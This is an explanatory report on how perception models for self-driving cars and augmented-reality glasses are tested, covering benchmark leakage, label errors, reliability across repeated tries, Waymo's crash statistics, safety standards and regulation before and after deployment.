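Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test scenes came from different places, trained each model once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The driving score, out of 100, falls if, for example, the planned path leaves the road or comes too close to another object.

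| Model | Trained on original division | Trained on separate places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (the car's own motion only) | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its loss roughly indicates how much of the other models' loss comes from other differences between the two training sets. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed in the same direction, and only 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the original division also drew stretches of road that no camera could see. On nuScenes, another driving benchmark, separating the training and test places cut one model's mapping accuracy by 59%.

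An earlier paper concluded that good driving scores were unlikely to come from memorised locations, but it relied partly on artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested on the original recordings, two models scored about 11 points lower there. Remembering streets could help a robotaxi that drives the same ones every day, but for a company planning to enter a new city, the original scores overstate how well the models would perform.

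A similar problem arises when test images leak into the training data, which is easy to overlook when both come from the web. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, looked for ImageNet's validation images in LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, and then tested a model trained on LAION. It was right on 67.7% of the images with a near-identical copy in LAION and 53.5% of the rest. Only 2,281 of the 50,000 images had such a copy, so removing them lowered the overall score by just 0.64 points. Leakage may not explain the whole 14-point gap, since pictures that circulate widely may be easier to recognise.

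Leakage can even lower a score. ImageNet's training set contains copies of 789 validation images, and 778 of these are labelled differently in the two sets. A standard classifier, ResNet50, scored 80.4% overall but 29.2% on those 778, apparently because it had memorised the training labels, which were marked wrong in the test.

### Wrong and missing labels

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four standard detection benchmarks. Annotators drew a box around every object they could find, and at least 11 people then judged the category of each object. The new labels contain 40% more objects than the originals for COCO's validation images and 60% more for KITTI, a set of street scenes. Most of the added objects are small, partly hidden or crowded together. The objects missing from KITTI's original labels that are clear cases and at least 40 pixels tall equal 2.4% of the original total.

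A missing label can move a score in either direction. If the third box in the pedestrian example contains a real person whom the annotators overlooked, average precision should be 0.80 instead of 0.69. If the annotators also overlooked two distant people whom the detector missed, it should be 0.57. Relabelling had both effects on real detectors (average precision × 100):

| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
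|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |

The paper concludes that rankings remain largely stable. That is fair for COCO, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six detectors to first. RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L were trained on KITTI's original labels, and the new labels cover regions that the original rules exclude from scoring, so part of these two detectors' very large fall comes from the change in rules. The rankings of vision-language models also changed considerably when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected COCO labels used to test whether models report objects that are not in the picture.

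### Tuning on the test

Developers often try many versions of a model and report the best. If they pick it by its test score, that score includes some luck. If thirty models were each right 90% of the time, their scores on a test of 100 images would typically vary by 3 points, and the best score would average about 96% if the models' errors were independent. With 10,000 images, the best score would average 90.6%.

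In practice the inflation is often small, partly because versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and picked the best of 30 settings using either the test set or separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, picking on the test set added only 0.08 to 0.18 points. Rankings barely changed when every model had this advantage. When only one model had it, that model moved up in 18 of 40 cases. The settings were chosen at random, so a team that studies each result before choosing the next setting could gain more.

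Scores from small tests are less reliable. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a competition entry that its developers refined using a public score based on 103 frames. Large improvements in that score carried over to the hidden test images, but small ones did not.

### Averages that hide rare groups

Imagine a classifier for a car's camera that is right on 99% of 10,000 test images. One image in 100 comes from a wet lens at night, and on those the classifier is right only 60% of the time:

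| Images | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet lens at night | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 9,840 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

Errors are 66 times as frequent when the lens is wet, but fixing all the wet-lens errors would raise the overall score only to 99.4%. A developer could raise it by the same amount by fixing 40 of the 60 errors on the other images, which might be much easier.

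An overall score can hide weaker performance on small objects. Penquitt and colleagues tested detectors on the relabelled COCO images, using a version of average precision that also compares a model's class probabilities with those of human annotators. Grounding DINO scored 55.1 overall, but 78.8 on large objects and 38.4 on small ones. OWL-ViT scored 35.8 overall and 14.0 on small objects. A distant pedestrian appears small in an image, so the small-object scores are more relevant to a car than the overall scores.

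Averages can also hide complete failures. After the change to separate places in the NAVSIMv1 experiment, the share of scenes on which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its average on the remaining scenes fell only from 92.5 to 91.1.

The best model overall may not be the best at what a particular device needs. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

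### Harmless errors, dangerous errors and whole encounters

Average precision gives a missed car the same weight whether it is parked in another lane or stopped directly ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object *R* metres ahead that moves at constant speed, the earlier stopping-distance formula, with *v* as the closing speed and *t* as the car's reaction time, gives

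braking needed = *v*² / 2(*R* − *vt*)

With a closing speed of 15 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a missed car 60 metres ahead requires gentle braking of 2.0 m/s². At 20 metres it requires 7.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop. On two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the danger thresholds chosen for the study.

Scores for single frames also don't measure how long an error lasts. In one recording, tracking software reported a non-existent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Braking for the false object would not have exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but over the whole event it would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. In another recording, a detection system missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds.

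Recall measures how often a detector finds a pedestrian, but not whether its misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10 frames out of 100, giving a recall of 90%. Tracking software can bridge the gaps if the misses are scattered, but if all ten are consecutive, a car at 54 km/h travels 15 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

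### Best performance and dependable performance

A test that asks each question once, or counts a question as correct if any of several tries succeeds, does not show whether a model will succeed every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had answered each original correctly.

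Eighteen models answered every question six times. If a model is right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. At least one of any four tries will be right, but the chance that all four are right is only 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies these chances across a family, so all 16 tries must succeed.

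| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 100% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed. The column for at least one success is a generous measure of ability, since a model only has to answer one of the four versions correctly once. The gap between the last two columns was widest for small, fast models, which a developer might choose for glasses to reduce delay.

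If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a strict score of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It reached 92.4% because it mostly fails the same few questions every time. Testers can find these failures with a single try, but a short test may miss occasional ones. A device can reduce occasional failures by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

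An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. In most of these errors, the models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image. More reasoning time helped far less with vision than with other tasks. Between low and high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

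Different models often failed the same question, which limits the value of comparing their answers. In one group of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly handled the other three well. In *HumanSightBench*, eight models all failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions in each of three runs.

These figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and many of the images are AI-generated. People working alone without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, so not all of the questions are trivial.

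Models did much worse on another test of tasks that people find easy. The tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) require looking repeatedly at different parts of an image, for example to count its separate regions. People averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. GPT-5.5 is out of date and newer models may do much better, but a high score on one set of easy visual questions doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

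### Judging models inside an augmented scene

In augmented reality, a model with a low average error can still make virtual objects look wrong. *AR as an Evaluation Playground* (Ganj, Zhao and Guo, 2026) describes ARCADE, a platform that records a real scene once and replays it with different depth or lighting models so that people can judge the results for themselves. Users can place a virtual teapot on a table, move a virtual plane back and forth to check which real objects cover it, or inspect the scene as a cloud of three-dimensional points.

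The researchers' own tests with ARCADE revealed flaws that the usual metrics missed. On a standard indoor benchmark, the depth model Depth Anything V2 has about a quarter less error than ZoeDepth. But in one scene, both models apparently placed real surfaces much too far away. To produce the same overlap, a virtual plane had to be 0.75 metres away with depth from Apple's ARKit and 1.3 metres away with depth from either model. A headset with this error could draw a virtual cup in front of a hand that should hide it. ZoeDepth also failed to capture the shape of a large monitor. But ARKit is an imperfect reference, because it wrongly made the plane appear in front of a reflective laptop screen.

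For lighting, the models' ranking depended on the metric. A model called XiheNet had the lowest error on one metric and the highest on another. DiffusionLight had the best scores overall, but it made some teapots unnaturally bright and left out directional shadows.

Reference measurements can also change with the lighting. When the team opened the curtains without moving the camera, Depth Anything V2's relative error rose by 40%. They attribute the rise to worse readings from the depth sensor that supplied the reference measurements, though the extra light also changed the model's input image.

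Fifteen students who work on computer vision or machine learning then tried ARCADE. On average, they rated it 4.67 out of 5 for judging whether a depth model suits a task and 4.53 for finding failures quickly. The study did not check whether the tool led them to choose better models. Only 47% said they usually tested models in realistic applications, and the rest named engineering effort as the main obstacle.

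### Better tests and what they cost

Reporting results by condition would reveal the 60% accuracy in the wet-lens example, but a figure from 100 images is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 370 images. If the condition occurs in 1% of ordinary footage, the tester must collect about 37,000 images or stage the condition. Detailed results also make it easier to tune a model to the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports that feedback on several criteria produces more false winners, meaning models that come first on a reused test but not on fresh data.

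A paired test, which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, is better at showing why accuracy falls. GlassGround did this by photographing the same phone screens with several devices. When Poh and colleagues scored each of the two versions of Latent TransFuser on its own test set, the difference was 0.3 points, but on identical scenes it was 3.8. They had to train every model twice to answer only one question.

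Weighting errors by their effect on the task helps distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), for example, separates missed objects that could affect a car's plan from those that could not. But the weights depend on assumptions that someone has to choose. In the braking formula from Kaul and colleagues, raising the reaction time from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds turns the hard stop at 20 metres into an unavoidable crash. A headset also needs different weights from a car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against the collision rate of a simulated car, which is good evidence that the metric is relevant but requires a working driving system.

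Better labels and secret tests also have drawbacks. Relabelling COCO's 5,000 validation images took at least 566,000 judgements about category alone, at 11 per object. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to prevent leakage, so outsiders cannot check those answers for mistakes.

Whole-device tests capture the effects of the camera, thresholds and other software, and their results can be very different from those for the model alone. For example, stickers that fooled research models mostly failed on production cars. These tests need finished hardware, and if the device fails, the tester needs records from every step to find the cause. They are also slow. A computer can score thousands of images in minutes, but a car cannot pass a real sign nearly enough times in a day to prove that it is safe against rare events.

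## Testing and approval before deployment, and checks afterwards

After a recognition model scores well on a benchmark, a company still has to test how the whole car behaves, including when the model is wrong, before letting the car drive itself among people. These tests usually become slower, more expensive and more realistic as they go on, and the most realistic take place on public roads.

### From recordings to passengers

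The cheapest test, called replay, runs new software on sensor data from earlier drives. The images contain real glare and dirt, computers can process thousands of hours of them overnight, and engineers can keep every past failure as a permanent test. Replay suits recognition because the right label for a recorded frame does not depend on what the software does next.

Replay suits driving much less well, because the software's actions do not affect the recording. Suppose new software steers half a degree too far to the left. In a replay, every frame shows the road from the original car's position, so the error never grows. On a real road at 15 m/s, a car that kept this heading for ten seconds would end up 1.3 metres to the left, possibly in the next lane. Likewise, if the original driver braked for a cyclist, the cyclist stays at a safe distance in the recording even when the new software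 would have driven on. Engineers call replay an open-loop test, as opposed to a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what happens next.

In simulation, a vehicle's actions affect what happens next, and engineers can stage crashes without hurting anyone. But many simulators save computation by giving the planning software a ready-made list of objects, so they cannot reveal recognition failures. Others generate camera images, and the reliability of their results depends on how closely those images match real ones. Simulated people also have to react sensibly, because a pedestrian who only follows a recorded path can walk into a car that has stopped in a different place than it did in the recording.

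Waymo reports that in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes that people make, but weaker evidence about those that only software makes, such as driving round a school bus to get out of its way.

Track tests use the real camera, brakes and weather, with a dummy in place of a person. Each run takes staff and time, so testers can cover only a few situations, and a manufacturer that knows the test can tune its cars to pass. Small changes to a familiar test can therefore expose new failures. In tests published in 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph in the dark towards a dummy crossing the road, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy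 in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The Honda did not slow down for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which people wear at night so that drivers will notice them. The tests do not show why, but the strips may break up the outline of a body or be rare in the training images. A test with only one dark outfit, or with only the Subaru, would have missed the problem.

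Next, the company tests the car on public roads with a trained supervisor ready to take over. This exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to stage. But when the supervisor brakes, engineers can't observe whether the car would have stopped by itself, so they have to simulate the next few seconds. The supervisor can also stop paying attention, as happened before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

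The last stage is a limited release without a supervisor, in a few districts and in good weather. The company can learn only at this stage how driverless cars deal with police officers, breakdowns or passengers who leave a door open. The release also exposes other road users to risk without their consent.

### Proving that a rare failure is rare

Serious failures are so infrequent that a clean record may mean little. If a system averages *λ* failures per mile and they occur independently, the probability of none in *n* miles is

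P(no failures) = exp(−*λn*)

If a car fails at an average rate of *λ* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure drops to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies on a test track, where 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in less than about 1% of runs.

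The US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that a system causes fewer than 1.09, a company needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles without a death, or about 275 million. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
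| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 964 million |

A system with half the benchmark death rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing them without one. A test that allowed for some deaths would need nearly 2 billion miles to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the system was better than the benchmark.

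No company can drive that far before release. Testers therefore count more frequent events, such as injuries, airbag deployments and near misses. Counting these gives results sooner, but a system that rarely hits anything could still have an unusual flaw that kills people.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and most of its competitors do not, so it is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can properly study. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. These are its own figures, in crashes per million miles:

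| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its vehicles have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

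*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and the data on human drivers' crashes come from police records for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile makes Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

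One adjustment favours Waymo. The company raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which are about 32% of the total by a national estimate. That estimate may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The other two rows have no such adjustment.

IIHS, which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Robotaxi companies long had to report damage as minor as a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report minor damage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of them. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million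 miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The judgement is subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The results also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco's low figure is odd because Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes, a count of all crashes will make human drivers there look safer than they are, but a count of injuries may not.

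The same studies contain some indirect evidence about recognition. A car that often brakes for objects that aren't there should often be rear-ended. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, so needless hard braking is probably not a large problem. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

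### What the comparison leaves out

One objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, but this only partly answers the objection because the comparison does not isolate careful drivers.

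Empty robotaxis can distort comparisons of crash severity with human-driven vehicles, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 driverless crashes from several operators and found that someone was injured in 43.8% of those with a passenger in the robotaxi and 13.8% of those without. The share for human-driven vehicles was 65.6%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between robotaxis and human-driven vehicles.

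Jang compares how bad crashes are once they happen, not how often they happen, so the result does not mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. As a rough check, suppose that 43.8% of Waymo's crashes involved an injury, as in Jang's occupied group, instead of the 28.1% for all driverless crashes. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo also notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

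For this subject, the table's most important omission is failures that did not cause a crash. For example, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. The freeway failures would have been left out anyway, because the comparison excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on such roads, but it is of little use for judging another company's cars, driving in a snowy city or the accuracy of the detector.

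### Standards that call for an argument

Since mileage cannot settle the matter before release, the main safety standards tell developers to build an argument from many kinds of evidence.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then reduce the known hazards through design and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is hard to know when to stop searching, since developers may find nothing new simply because they are looking in the wrong places.

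ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to machine learning. A developer must turn a safety goal for the car into requirements for the model and its data. For example, if the car has to stop for people in wheelchairs at night, the training and test sets need enough images of them in the dark, and the developer must show how this requirement guided the choice of images. The specification also covers monitoring after release.

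UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists topics that the argument must address and calls for independent assessment. The developer must also choose indicators that would show when a claim in the argument is no longer true. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 100,000 stopped school buses, then count the illegal passes and withdraw the claim if there are too many.

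None of the three sets a minimum recall for pedestrians or a required number of test miles. That is reasonable because a delivery robot at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway need different limits. But it leaves the developer to propose what counts as safe enough, and the developer's safety argument can rest on a bad assumption even if it is long and well organised.

### What the law requires of cars

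The United Nations has now based its rules on the same idea. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two separate agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

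The first of these is not quite final, because member countries can still object. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and countries have six months from the notice to object.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation's main requirements: a system for managing safety within the company, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely on such evidence more than on strict pass/fail tests. Approval authorities will therefore have to judge arguments, and they are still working out how. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers topics such as when to trust a simulation, and the first workshop on applying the rules was not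 held until October. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the regulations a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

The EU has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It also requires automatic emergency braking, and since July 2026 every new car's system has had to respond to pedestrians and cyclists as well as to other vehicles. The EU AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law and matters more for cameras that identify faces in public. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

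In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, none of which requires a driverless car to pass a recognition test. NHTSA can test cars afterwards and order recalls. States decide who may operate driverless cars, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic braking that can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. NHTSA projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, and set a deadline of September 2029, with another year for small manufacturers. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review the rule. By April 2026, manufacturers were "in limbo" over whether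 and in what form it would take effect, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). In November, NHTSA proposed a delay to 2031.

### Headsets and glasses

Augmented reality has nothing comparable. In 2023, NIST interviewed nine people who evaluate augmented reality devices for a living (Goad, Mangold and Furman, 2023, *It’s Not Always What the Eye Can See*). They relied mainly on users' comments and questionnaires, and complained of a lack of consistency and standards across devices. All of them began testing in a laboratory or similar setting. One mostly stayed there because the devices worked less well in outdoor glare, a weakness buyers would want to know about. Another had seen demonstrations "run perfectly" but still needed to try the product in the company's own factory. Nine interviews cannot represent the whole industry, but other researchers have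 since encountered similar problems.

Manufacturers do not disclose which point on a headset its reported position refers to, so Hu and colleagues had to work this out for each of five devices before comparing them. They moved each device slowly in front of motion-capture cameras and found the offset that best aligned the device's recording with the cameras' recording. They describe their work as the first standardised framework for comparing tracking across devices. It came from a university in 2025, years after most of the devices went on sale.

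UL 8400 (2023) covers the physical safety of headsets, including batteries, heat and harmful light, and ISO/IEC 5927 (2024) gives guidance on setting them up and using them safely. ISO/IEC 18520 (2019) describes how to benchmark camera-based tracking, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes how to measure a classifier's accuracy. Both are voluntary and set no pass mark. A manufacturer can apparently sell consumer glasses in the United States or the EU without testing how often they misidentify objects or how far their labels drift. Buyers of face recognition products can at least compare them using NIST's public tests.

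Medicine is the main exception. To sell a headset for guiding surgery in the United States, a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration and normally has to submit measurements of the headset's accuracy. It makes sense to exempt games from these requirements, but less sense to exempt glasses that read medicine labels to blind people.

### Incident reports as a test that never ends

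Many failures appear only after release, so evaluation continues through incident reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. These reports helped the agency find defects and made the IIHS study possible, but they are much less useful for tracking safety over time.

The biggest gap is mileage, which companies do not have to report, so the number of crashes cannot be converted into a crash rate. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting a crash closer to the one for police reports, so a fall in reports after that date does not show that the cars improved. Companies fill in the forms differently too. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for "none" will find almost only Waymo crashes.

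The companies also write the descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to sort them by type of crash and compared the results with the coded parts of the forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way from the text. Some descriptions also left out the facts that made a crash serious. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as too minor for a police report because the text never mentioned the airbag. The omissions may not be deliberate, but a system that relies on the text will underestimate how bad some crashes were. Tesla also admitted that gaps in its data kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, so some never reach the forms.

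David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks the current data is too poor for regulators to monitor driverless cars continuously as fleets grow. There seems to be no system for collecting reports of smart glasses giving wrong answers or misplacing arrows.

A recall adds another test, because the company has to name a cause and a remedy, and later incidents show whether it was right. NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus repair is one example.

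### Why an update reopens the question

Most of these remedies are software updates, and an update can create new failures while it removes old ones. Suppose a new detector fixes 60 of 100 known failures but makes mistakes on 100 of the 100,000 images that the old one got right. A team that re-tested only the known failures would see the 60 repairs and miss the 100 new errors. Developers therefore also need to re-test cases that the old version handled correctly. Even then, a change to one part of the system can cause problems in another, which is how Waymo's school-bus fault arose.

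Mileage from earlier versions is also weaker evidence about the new one. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, correctly arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Its fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week, judging by its totals for March and June 2026, so a software version used for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. Even with no deaths in that time, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human benchmark. More common events are more informative. At its usual rate, Waymo would expect about 9 airbag crashes in those eight weeks. If an update doubled that number to 18 or 19, the company would probably notice, but only after the extra crashes had happened.

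An assistant that runs in the cloud can change even less noticeably. The company can replace the model on its server while the glasses look the same. A blind wearer who spent weeks learning which answers to trust may have to relearn this and not know it.

### Approval before sale or certification by the maker

The case for approval before sale is strongest when a product endangers people who don't use it. Pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in a limited release, and a recall comes too late for the first person a defect injures. An outside reviewer can also reject a weak argument that the company's own staff might accept as a launch date approaches. When countries accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer needs only one, but it may seek it from the most lenient authority.

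Supporters of self-certification argue that the manufacturer knows its system far better than any official, and that liability and recalls give it reason to be careful. Approval can also be slow. The global regulation took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a system is safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing a slightly better system early prevented more harm than waiting for a much better one.

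That argument depends on knowing that the system is better, which nobody can show from crash data before release. It is convincing for Waymo's cars on the city streets they have driven for years, but much less so for a newcomer with a few million supervised miles. Self-certification also works best where a standard sets a definite requirement, as the braking rule would. No such federal standard exists for recognition in driverless cars, so a US manufacturer can comply fully without showing anyone how well its car detects a child.

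Approval has a similar weakness, because an authority that approves one version of the software has not examined the next. UN rules already require manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved feature and to return to the authority if it does. This would catch a fault like the school-bus one only if the manufacturer realised beforehand that a change in prediction could cause it.
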